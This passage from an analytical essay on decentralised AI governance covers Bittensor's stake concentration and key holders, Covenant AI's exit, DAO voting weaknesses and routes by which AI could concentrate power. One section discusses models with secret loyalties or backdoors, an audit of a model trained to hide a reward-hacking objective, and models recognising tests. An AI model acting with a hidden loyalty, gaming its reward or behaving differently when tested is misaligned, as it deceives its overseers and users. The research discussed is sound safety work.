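| Gini coefficient | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| HHI | 0.089 | 0.049 |

In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. Concentration was lower in subnets that were older or had more participants.

The Gini coefficient overstates the concentration of control because it counts the many miners' wallets with hardly any stake. An HHI of 0.089 is about what 11 equal holders would produce, and the American antitrust guideline that Lui and Sun quote treats anything below 0.15 as unconcentrated. But that guideline is for judging competition between sellers, and 11 equal sellers may compete well on price. Among 11 equal validators, any six can together set everyone's pay.

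The number of wallets also doesn't match the number of people, because one person can own several wallets and a validator's wallet can carry the stake of thousands of customers who have delegated their tokens to it. Only the wallet's operator matters for the scoring.

Lui and Sun then used correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, to test whether rewards followed stake or quality. For validators, the correlation between stake and rewards was 0.80–0.95. For miners, it was 0.50–0.80, while the correlation between rewards and "trust", a score based on the validators' judgements, was only 0.10–0.30. They conclude that the network rewards wealth much more than good work.

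The evidence for miners is weaker than this suggests. Trust measures the validators' opinion, and the data include no independent test of the miners' output. The formula for a miner's pay also doesn't include the miner's own stake. Successful miners may keep their earnings as stake, in which case the rewards produced the stake, not the reverse.

The proposed remedies have similar limits. In one simulation, Lui and Sun based miners' pay partly or wholly on trust, which raised the correlation between trust and pay by up to 0.36. Adding trust to the pay formula almost guarantees some rise, so the result does not show that miners would do better work. In another simulation, they capped the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile, the amount that 88% of wallets do not exceed. A majority then required about 20% of wallets instead of 1–2%. This simulation assumes that tokens stay where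 they are, but a large holder could avoid the cap by spreading its tokens over many wallets.

All these figures describe the network before February 2025, and Lui and Sun expected the change in that month to affect them considerably.

### Who produces the blocks and changes the software

Even if tokens were spread equally, their holders would not control the blockchain. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only an approved group of computers can add blocks, and that a block becomes final when more than two thirds of the group's voting weight supports it. Anyone can run a computer that checks the chain, but neither this nor owning TAO gives them a place in the group. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* says that the approved computers are run by the Rao Foundation, which also develops the core software.

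Three people, known as the Triumvirate, have the power to change Bittensor's software. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, they control "sudo", a function that can carry out any privileged operation, including replacing the chain's rules. Using it requires two of their three signatures. Blockworks reports that the three are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names, and that only they can pause or upgrade the blockchain.

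Bittensor's token holders have no vote. *Governance* (2024) described a two-chamber parliament in which a Senate of the largest validators had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by majority. Bittensor has since removed the Senate from its software, though CVJ.CH still described it as part of the system in March 2026.

Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out a replacement. A group of up to 20 selected members could submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one within seven days. An approved proposal would then go to reviewers, who would include up to 16 large stakeholders and up to 16 owners of highly priced subnets. It would take effect after one or two days unless at least 51% of the reviewers (17 if all 32 seats are filled) objected.

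This would give people outside the foundation back the veto they lost with the Senate. But a reviewer could not put forward a proposal against the Triumvirate's wishes, and not voting would count as consent. If 20 reviewers did not vote, the remaining 12 could not block a proposal. Ordinary token holders would still have no vote.

The plan was not yet in operation in August 2026, and Bittensor's list of upgrades up to October does not include it. The same list shows 11 numbered upgrades in July and August, which changed how subnets earn money and who can own them, among other things. One of them made it cheaper to take over a subnet, and the next reversed this within the month. A small group can evidently change the rules for other people's businesses as quickly as it can correct mistakes.

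### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI operated three subnets, one each for training models, refining them and supplying computing power. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, attributes a 90% rise in the price of TAO in March 2026 to Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model.

On 9 April its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving, and the price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his main accusation, that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. Steeves had resigned as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February. He replied on X on 10 April, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

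| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply | What public records could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He could not do this; he sold some of their tokens, which affects payments like any other sale | Whether payments fell after sales or after a privileged transaction |
| He took away the company's power to moderate its chat channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism | Little, because the channels are not on the blockchain |
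| He declared its infrastructure obsolete | He did not know what this referred to | Little |
| He sold tokens to put pressure on the company | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in its teams | The size and time of the sales, but not the motive |

The first charge and the first reply may both be partly true. Traders exchange a subnet's token for TAO in an automatic pool, which keeps the product of its two holdings constant. If a pool contains 10,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens, a token costs 0.1 TAO. Selling 5,000 tokens to the pool yields 476 TAO and lowers the price by 9%. A large investor can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens, without any special privilege. Steeves also said that the three subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their rewards.

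A privileged change to the payments would have needed two of the Triumvirate's signatures and would have left a record on the chain. The Block mentions no such transaction, but reports that Steeves did not answer the charge about his influence over the Triumvirate.

Dare also sold tokens. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, a news site within the Bittensor community, traces to his wallets two transactions made within hours of the announcement and worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. Many investors accused him of cashing in at their expense. The records show that he sold, but not whether he left in order to sell or sold because he was leaving. His profit also has no bearing on whether his description of the network was correct.

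On the day of the announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published what it described as internal documents and an analysis of the blockchain. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers had signed within minutes. Anyone can check on the blockchain which keys signed an upgrade and when, but other evidence is needed to establish who controlled a key or a computer and whether the signers had discussed the upgrade beforehand.

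Dare wrote that the network's basic promise, that no single entity controls it, was false. Bittensor's own documentation supports him, since it shows that three employees of one foundation can change everything. It does not establish that one man directs the three. In a June essay summarised in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, Steeves acknowledged that Bittensor is not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is, and that he decides its direction with a small group of engineers.

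He defended this arrangement by arguing that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions and that decentralising too early would preserve a mediocre design. He noted that Bitcoin's inventor also ran it for its first two and a half years. Steeves expects to hand over control by about the end of 2027. Bittensor's network started in January 2021, so by then it would have been under central direction for almost seven years.

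### Leaving or copying the network

Defenders of blockchain networks often argue that central control matters little because dissatisfied participants can leave, or copy the software and start again under other rules. They say this forces founders to behave well to keep people.

Covenant AI was able to leave with its staff and research, and its model was already public under a licence that allows anyone to use it. Someone who leaves an ordinary company usually has to give up all of these. The departure also hurt the network, whose subnet tokens lost over $300 million in value, according to TAO Daily. Steeves began announcing reforms the same evening.

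But the company could not take the subnets with it, or the people who worked and invested in them. macrozack reports in *From crisis to conviction*, an issue of a community newsletter, that Steeves had restarted the training subnet within about a week. Miners who wanted to keep earning TAO had to stay, and investors who had not sold in time bore much of the loss, while the person who knew about the departure in advance could leave most easily.

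Covenant AI had been a subnet owner, and the reforms that followed unexpectedly made such owners easier to remove while leaving the Triumvirate's powers unchanged. The main reform, "conviction", lets people lock up a subnet's tokens for a long period and gives those with the largest commitment a claim to own the subnet. It also protects investors against an owner who suddenly sells everything, as Dare did. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, takeovers needed a sudo transaction before they could begin. The plans would also let the selected proposers vote to stop payments to subnets that abuse the system.

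Copying the network would have been legal because its software is open source. The copy could also have kept the old list of who owns how many tokens. But nobody would have to buy the new tokens, and without a market price they would attract few miners. The new network would also need its own block producers, users and exchanges. Instead of copying the network, Covenant AI announced that it would continue its work outside Bittensor.

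Being able to copy the software is a stronger protection where nobody holds a master key. In Bitcoin We Trust's opinion piece *Bitcoin Has No Leaders. So Who Just Fired Luke Dashjr?* describes how other Bitcoin developers removed Dashjr, a long-serving colleague, as an editor of the official collection of proposals. He lost influence, but he can still publish his own version of the software and persuade others to run it. A Bittensor participant who rejects an upgrade can also run different software, but only the approved computers can add blocks to the chain on which TAO has its value.

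### Voting with tokens

A DAO would replace the master key with votes by its token holders. How far this spreads power depends on the voting rule and how many holders vote.

Under the usual rule of one vote per token, people who own more tokens have more voting power. Low turnout increases the power of large holders further. If holders vote only 10% of all tokens, anyone with slightly more than 5% can decide the result alone. Someone with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens has little reason to spend an evening reading a technical proposal when their vote will almost certainly not change the result.

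Delegation is meant to help with this. Holders assign their votes to someone who follows the subject, and can withdraw them later. It raises the share of tokens that take part, but it also collects many people's votes in a few hands. Staking in Bittensor works in a similar way, because TAO holders place their tokens behind a validator, who gains influence over the scores. They receive a share of the validator's income in return. If a validator with 10,000 TAO behind it earns 50 TAO and keeps a 10% commission, someone who contributed 100 TAO receives

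0.9 × (100 / 10,000) × 50 = 0.45 TAO

This payment gives holders a reason to look for a validator with high earnings and a low commission, but much less reason to ask how carefully the validator tests AI models.

Quadratic voting is designed to limit the advantage of wealth directly. Casting *v* votes costs *v*² tokens, so each additional vote costs more than the last. A holder of 10,000 tokens can cast 100 votes, while a hundred people with 100 tokens each can cast 10 votes each, or 1,000 in total, even though both sides have the same number of tokens.

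The rich holder can get around this by opening 100 accounts and putting 100 tokens in each. Every account casts 10 votes, so the same person now has 1,000. In general, dividing *T* tokens equally among *k* accounts gives

*k* × √(*T*/*k*) = √(*k* × *T*)

votes. With 10,000 accounts of one token each, the holder has 10,000 votes, exactly as many as under one token, one vote. Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. On a blockchain where opening an account costs almost nothing, quadratic voting without identity checks therefore benefits mainly those who are willing to cheat.

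Large holders could also get around Lui and Sun's remedies for Bittensor by splitting their stake across wallets. Besides the cap, Lui and Sun simulated counting the square root of each wallet's stake, which is the formula for quadratic votes. Bittensor limits the number of participants in a subnet, so splitting a stake there is harder than opening accounts for a vote, but they did not simulate what a determined holder could achieve. The planned reviewing body has a related weakness. It allows subnet owners at most one seat per account, however many subnets the account owns, but someone who keeps each subnet in a separate account could still qualify for several seats.

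A DAO could require proof that each voter is a different person. Somebody would then have to examine passports, scan faces or vouch for members, and whoever did this would decide who can vote. Checking identities would also end the anonymity that many of these networks promise. Steeves counts the lack of identity checks as one way in which Bittensor is already decentralised.

### What a vote cannot enforce

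Even if a DAO votes fairly, its decision may not take effect. A smart contract can carry out a decision to pay a developer or change a fee, but it cannot enforce a decision about an AI model that runs on computers outside the blockchain.

Suppose a DAO pays a company to train a medical chatbot, and the DAO's members vote that the chatbot must never recommend a dose without a warning. The vote can change the contract, but someone at the company still has to prepare new training examples, run the training and install the new weights. If the company ignores the vote, the contract can withhold payment or take the company's deposit, but only if it receives reliable evidence of what the company did.

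A cryptographic commitment to the new weights and a TEE could show which version the servers run, and testers could check whether that version gives the warning in a sample of conversations. Proving that the company trained it on the agreed data still takes far too much computation for large models. The DAO would also have to trust the testers and vote on how to select and pay them.

A DAO can withhold money, but a company that earns more from its own customers can accept the loss and keep the old model running. Once the weights are public, the DAO cannot withdraw them. Members who had voted against Covenant AI's departure could have stopped its payments or chosen another team to run its subnets, but they could not have made Dare's engineers stay or recalled the copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

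In the Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public helped write principles for a model, and their choices took effect because Anthropic trained a model on them. A DAO that owned its own computers and employed its own engineers would be in a stronger position than one that hired an outside company, because it could dismiss staff who ignored a vote. But a smart contract cannot guard a data centre or sign every kind of employment contract, so people would have to do this for the members, and those people would have the passwords to the machines that run the model.

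## Whether these measures can keep power from concentrating

Whoever has the passwords to the machines can ignore a DAO's vote, a company's board or a government's inspectors. How dangerous this is depends on what those people could do with AI and who could stop them. Supporters of decentralised AI worry that a small group could control AI, or use it to control others, so completely that voters, courts, competitors and employees could no longer correct the situation.

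Power could concentrate in at least five ways. A company could withdraw a model that many people depend on, or a state could order it to do so. Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, or the leaders of a laboratory could use an unreleased model for their own ends. The owners of computing power could also come to dominate the economy without deceiving anyone.

### The case for spreading control

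*d/acc* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and that disperse power instead of giving it to an elite that decides right and wrong for everyone. The name is short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin's models are democratic Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Asia that long escaped state control, rather than the medieval lord in his castle. He fears that superintelligent AI, if built in the wrong way, could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

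His argument doesn't depend on today's AI companies having bad intentions. A well-meaning company can get new leaders, or a government can take it over. If its system has a single point of control, the new leaders or the government will then control the whole system.

Buterin is more cautious about the tools. In *The Promise and Challenges of Crypto + AI Applications* (2024), he wrote that using blockchains to build one shared, trusted AI is promising but very hard to get right. Nobody can check a secret model, but making it public lets attackers practise on their own copy until they find an input that fools it.

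Ben Goertzel, one of the founders of SingularityNET, wants AI with human-level general abilities to develop on a network without an owner, much as the internet did. He expects that a company or a state would build such AI around its own narrow aims. *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues instead that no designer can know in advance what all users will need, so AI should draw on knowledge spread among many people, as markets and science do. This is a good reason to have many developers, but they would not need a blockchain.

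Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, see blockchains as a counterweight to AI's tendency to concentrate data, computing power and influence. One of their proposals is that people pool their data in cooperatives and decide together who may train on it. But they concede that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation, which also depends on design and governance. Bittensor, for example, uses a blockchain, but three people can change its software.

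Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls decentralised training a "political technology" in *Import AI 439* (2026). He estimates that about five companies, perhaps ten in the coming years, can gather enough computing power for a competitive model in any six-month period. Universities, governments and independent groups are not among them, but he thinks they could be if they pooled their computers.

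Clark doubts that such groups will ever fully match the leading companies, but they could still weaken those companies' bargaining power. Suppose a company's closed model saves a hospital $1 million a year, and the best model the hospital could run without the company's permission would save $800,000. Ignoring switching costs, the company could extract at most $200,000 a year by threatening to withdraw its model. If the alternative saved only $100,000, the company could extract up to $900,000.

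BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, drew a different lesson from Clark's remark, treating it as a long-term case for buying Bittensor's token, TAO. It also repeated a claim by the asset manager Grayscale that Chutes, which runs AI models through Bittensor, had become the leading provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Grayscale sells an investment product that holds TAO, so it profits from optimism about the network. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that Chutes' customers have any say in how Bittensor works.

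### When a company withdraws a model

A company can close its service, raise the price or exclude a customer. Neither a public log nor attestation could make a company continue a service it wanted to close. A log could prove that the company had promised to keep a model available, and users could check through attestation which model had produced an answer, in case the company had quietly substituted another. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Anthropic's Fable 5 already passes some questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model.

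Open weights solve most of this problem, because the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. Users still need suitable processors, and they do not get the developer's later improvements. Training a model over the internet is another option, although the best model trained from scratch this way so far, Covenant-72B, performs roughly as well as centrally trained models from 2023.

For a closed model, the company could place encrypted weights with several institutions and divide the key among custodians. A standard method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The company draws the line

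f(x) = 7 + 3x

where it has chosen the 3 at random, and gives three custodians the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two can reconstruct the line and read off its value at x = 0, which is the key. One custodian alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and clock arithmetic, and curves of a higher degree allow other rules, such as any five of nine custodians.

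The custodians could release the weights if the company stopped the service, and customers could check them against a hash the company had published earlier. The company would have to agree to this in advance. It would also have to trust the custodians, since any five of them could leak the model at any time.

### When a state orders access cut

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed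 the Commerce Department had sent it.

Anthropic said it had to exclude all customers to be sure of complying, which suggests it could not quickly tell which of them were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

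The letter contained no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) from what the company called verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about jailbreaks.

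After the government eased the restrictions on 26 June, about 100 organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland saw a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. They also report doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to AI models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration approved, at the government's request.

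A public log would have changed little, since Anthropic announced the order the same day. It could have helped more at the end, if both sides had published their agreement, or at least a cryptographic commitment to its text, so that outsiders could later check whether the terms had changed.

Zero-knowledge proofs could have narrowed the ban to foreigners. *d/acc* mentions using them with government identity documents, so that a person can prove a fact such as citizenship without revealing a name or passport number. Anthropic could then have kept serving Americans without collecting their passports. But this would also have made the order much easier to carry out. By Anthropic's account, the order recalled a model that served hundreds of millions of people. That gave both sides a strong reason to settle quickly. If only foreigners had lost access, the pressure to lift the ban would probably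 have been weaker. Better identity checks can therefore strengthen a state that wants to exclude particular groups.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, people abroad could have kept using their copies. The government could still have punished anyone in the United States who shared them. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, nobody could have repaired or withdrawn those copies.

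A decentralised network protects its users from such an order only if there is no obvious person to send it to. A government could send one to Bittensor's three key holders, or to Pluralis, which itself admits each machine to its training runs. It could also pressure the American chipmakers whose certificates make attestation possible. A network with developers, validators and hardware in many countries would be harder to stop, but so far the projects mostly depend on a small team.

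### When leaders keep the best model for themselves

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone trying to seize control of a country has historically needed the help of soldiers, officials and technicians, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need their consent. The danger is greatest if only that group has access to the most capable systems. For instance, the head of a laboratory could use thousands of copies of an unreleased model to plan strategy or break into computers while everyone else had only older models.

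How convincing this forecast is depends on how many people AI can replace. The proposed safeguards are mostly rules and institutions. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree that models must not help anyone seize power illegally, and independent auditors to check that the models follow this rule. They also want several parties to have access to powerful capabilities, so that no leader has sole access.

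A laboratory could build some of these rules into its hardware. It would encrypt the model's weights and let a protected processor release the key only to a program that records every request. For very large or unusual tasks, the program would require approval from three of five people. Every evening, the laboratory would publish a hash of the day's records, so inspectors could later tell whether anyone had deleted an entry.

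Suppose each of the five approvers has a 20% chance of going along with an abuse, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%, compared with 20% if one person decides alone. The improvement disappears if the head of the laboratory appoints five loyal friends, so the approvers would have to include people whom the leadership cannot dismiss.

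The arrangement also covers only the copies of the weights inside it. A leader who obtained another copy could run it on unprotected machines, and the record would still look complete. Someone who controls the building could also attack the processors directly with cheap equipment.

Open weights don't help before a model's release, which is when its developer has the greatest advantage. Training models across computers connected over the internet could in principle shorten the developer's lead, but these training runs are still far too small to do so.

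### Models with a hidden loyalty

A leader could also give other people access to a model that secretly serves the leader, which Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally until it had a good opportunity to act for the leader, for instance after an army had installed it. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, such a model might pass its loyalty on to the next one.

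Attestation would not protect an army from a backdoor in a model it had bought, since it would confirm only that the army was running that exact model. Commitments to the training data and code would hold the developer to its account of how it trained the model. But even truthful commitments do not rule out a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for a simple kind of network.

Ordinary testing is also likely to miss a model that rarely betrays its user. If the model does so on one in a billion inputs, a million randomly chosen tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. An intelligent model could also recognise when someone is testing it.

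Inspectors do better with more access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit mistakes in the system that scores its answers during training, then challenged four teams to find this hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is a reason for inspectors to ask for more than the ability to question a model. But the experiment involved a single model, whose trainers used no cryptography to hide the aim, so it cannot show how often inspectors would catch a careful conspirator.

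Open weights give everyone part of this access, although few developers also publish their training data. Internet-scale training with many contributors makes it harder for one person to control the whole process unobserved, but it also means more people could secretly tamper with the model. In the runs so far, the developer still chose the data and the design, and so was in the best position to plant a loyalty in the model.

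A buyer can limit the damage by using models from several unrelated suppliers and acting only when the models agree. This works poorly if the suppliers train their models on one another's outputs, because a hidden tendency could then spread from one model to another.

### When owners of computing power dominate the economy

The most gradual way for power to concentrate requires no secrecy. If AI systems take over much of today's paid work, more income goes to the owners of the machines, who can use it to buy more. Suppose one company owns 10% of the world's computing power and increases its stock by 30% a year, while everyone else's grows by 20%. After ten years, the company owns about 20%.

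*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which Clark discusses in *Import AI 447*, considers an economy in which machines do the vast majority of tasks. It concludes that how much people control and benefit from such an economy would depend on how they use their capacity to monitor and verify what the machines do. Proofs and attestations would make some of this checking easier. But if a few firms own the machines, being able to verify every calculation does not give other people a claim to the income.

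Open weights are of limited help in keeping power from concentrating, because they reduce the price of models but people still need processors to run them. If good models are free and processors are scarce, most of the profit goes to the owners of the processors. Open weights could therefore weaken companies that sell models while strengthening those that rent out data centres.

Networks like Bittensor try to attract smaller owners by paying them, but they are tiny compared with the largest technology companies. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion that year, or $2 billion a day. Bittensor's daily payout of new tokens, called TAO, was worth $1.2 million at the March 2026 price, roughly 1/1,600 of that daily spending. BTC-ECHO put the market value of all TAO at about $2.8 billion, less than a day and a half of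 the four companies' spending.

These figures measure different things, since some of the companies' money pays for projects other than AI and many participants in the network already own their hardware. But the gap would still be very large even if the comparison were off by a factor of a hundred. A network that pays for computing also pays the most to those who contribute the most, and one that weights influence by stake favours people who are already rich. Either kind of network might admit thousands of new owners without making ownership much more equal.

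The table brings the five routes together.

| Route | Public log | Attestation | Open weights | Internet-scale training | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company withdraws a model | Records broken promises | Reveals a substituted model | Existing copies keep working | Offers a weaker alternative | The company can close its own service |
| A state orders access cut | Could fix the terms of a settlement | Little; related identity proofs could narrow a ban but make it cheaper | Copies abroad keep working, even dangerous ones | Helps if no key holder is within the state's reach | The state's power over companies and chipmakers |
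| Leaders use an unreleased model | Exposes deleted records of use | Can enforce shared approval on known machines | No help before release | Could shorten the leaders' advantage | Undeclared copies and machines |
| A model has a hidden loyalty | Ties the developer to its account of the training | Confirms which model runs, not whom it serves | Lets more people inspect the model | More witnesses, but more possible saboteurs | No reliable test for loyalty |
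| Owners of computing power dominate | Could show who owns what | No effect on ownership | Cheaper models, possibly dearer processors | Pays smaller owners, in proportion to what they contribute | Unequal wealth |

### Who would adopt the tools

Companies do not have to adopt any of these tools, and they have good commercial reasons to choose only some. Apple lets users check the software on its AI servers because customers value their privacy. Customers would get much less direct benefit from a record of how a company's leaders use its unreleased models, and the leaders would lose some freedom. Without outside pressure, companies will therefore tend to adopt the tools that protect customers from rogue employees and hackers before those that restrict the companies' own leaders.

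Networks that do spread control are also harder to regulate. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, points out that AI policy assumes only a few organisations can gather enough computing power to train powerful models. A regulator can visit ten data centres much more easily than 10,000 garages. If internet-scale training succeeded, it would weaken both the leading companies and the authorities that supervise them.

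Buterin's emergency measure shows the same tension. In *d/acc*, he suggests preparing a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three new signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories could not pause one country's machines but not another's. Users could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain.

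This is an inventive way to prevent a safety measure from being used as a weapon. But it would work only if the few companies that make such chips built in the restriction and most powerful models needed their chips. Such a pause is easier to arrange when hardware production is concentrated. The three signatories would also hold extraordinary power over the world economy.

Alex Chalmers questions whether control over production can be spread at all. His essay for the Cosmos Institute, *When Decentralization Fails*, is about activists who want communities to own and govern small AI models, but several of his objections also apply to blockchain networks. He argues that somebody has to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes, and that an organised minority can take over the meetings. He also cites Marx's criticism of the anarchist Proudhon, that changing the owners does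 not decentralise production if the production process has to be central. Covenant-72B weakens this last objection because it was trained over the internet on scattered machines, but Bittensor's history supports the others.

### Professional bodies, competition law and public computing

Chalmers would rather have many independent institutions that can each refuse. A medical licensing body could decline to certify practices that use tools its members judge unsafe, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public hospital could choose not to buy the tools. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In the successful ones, the people who lived with the results made the rules, learned what worked by using the resource, and had several overlapping ways of catching violations. In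 Valencia, a water court has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between local groups of farmers.

If a medical body has tested one version of a model, attestation can show a hospital that its supplier still runs that version. Thousands of buyers would then see any change, and each would have a reason to object. One reader of the essay fairly objected to relying on such bodies, because taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars, for example, might call them unsafe to protect their jobs. Chalmers concedes that no number of institutions on the users' side can undo the concentration of power among the companies that build the leading models.

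Competition law deals with those companies more directly. A court can block a merger, break up a firm or order it to supply competitors on fair terms. Technical evidence would be especially useful for an order to supply. If a company has to offer rivals the same model it uses in its own products, it could publish one commitment to the weights and prove on a random sample of answers that its rivals and its own products both use that model. The court would have to measure speed and price separately, and the company could keep a better version for internal use.

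The law is also slow. The American government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a court decided on remedies in September 2025. If the largest AI training runs grow fivefold a year, they become about 3,000 times as large in that time. Breaking up a company may also come too late. Chalmers cites the social critic Ivan Illich's observation that some technologies reshape their surroundings until people cannot manage without them, as cars did with cities. If a hospital has replaced its medical secretaries with AI, having more suppliers to choose from would not end its dependence on AI.

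Public computing power would give universities and smaller firms an alternative. Li and colleagues call for governments to fund open models and datasets. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest at the end of 2025, would take roughly 350 million processor-hours on H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $700 million, which a large country could afford. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to the cost, and the state would have to pay again for each new generation of models.

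Publicly funded models would reduce dependence on companies but could increase dependence on the government that funds them. Open weights would reduce that risk for models the government had already released. A public log could show who received computing time and for what purpose, so that researchers whose applications were rejected could look for favouritism.

Statutory oversight would address both the states and the companies. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether the jailbreak let users do anything they could not already do with other public models, which people could test.

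A double-blind test like the 2026 pilots with Gemini could have helped answer that question. Officials would have supplied the jailbreak and Anthropic the weights of Fable 5, and the test would have counted the software flaws that Fable 5 and several public models found in the same tasks. A judge could then have compared the result with the official reason for the ban. Someone would still have had to decide how much additional risk justified taking the model away from its users. Under a statute, a named authority would make that decision, and a court could review its reasons.

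## Responsibility and enforcement when no single party is in charge

A law can name the authority that decides whether a model may stay in use, but that authority needs someone to carry out its decision. Legislators in Europe and California could largely assume that such a party existed, because training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it, and they do it in buildings that are hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Regulators can identify and locate the owner of such a site, and the owner has the money to pay a fine.

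### Where the thresholds lie

Both laws use the amount of computation as a first sign that a model might be dangerous, partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. Under guidelines on the EU's AI Act from the European Commission (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk". Its provider then has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, still has the 10²⁵ threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

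| Threshold | Legal effect | Covenant-72B, trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU: general-purpose model | 4.8 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: presumed systemic risk | About 1/21 of the threshold |
| 10²⁶ operations | California: frontier model | About 1/208 of the threshold |

INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below even the lowest threshold.

Because the thresholds are fixed, a community network could pass them long before it caught up with the leading companies. If community training runs grew fivefold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under two years and 10²⁶ in a little over three. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B was performing 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed, it would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 129 days. The speed estimate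 looks high, however, because it implies that the whole Covenant-72B run took only about six days.

The Commission must change the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary. If it raises them as the leading models grow, community models could stay below them indefinitely, although it can also designate an individual model that is below them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, and one factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. A blockchain that records every contribution to a training run could help them do so.

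### A model trained by 70 strangers

Suppose 70 anonymous operators, each with a small cluster of processors, find one another online and train a language model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A smart contract pays them in tokens, and no company coordinates the work. They publish the weights under a free licence. The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although each operator contributed only about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

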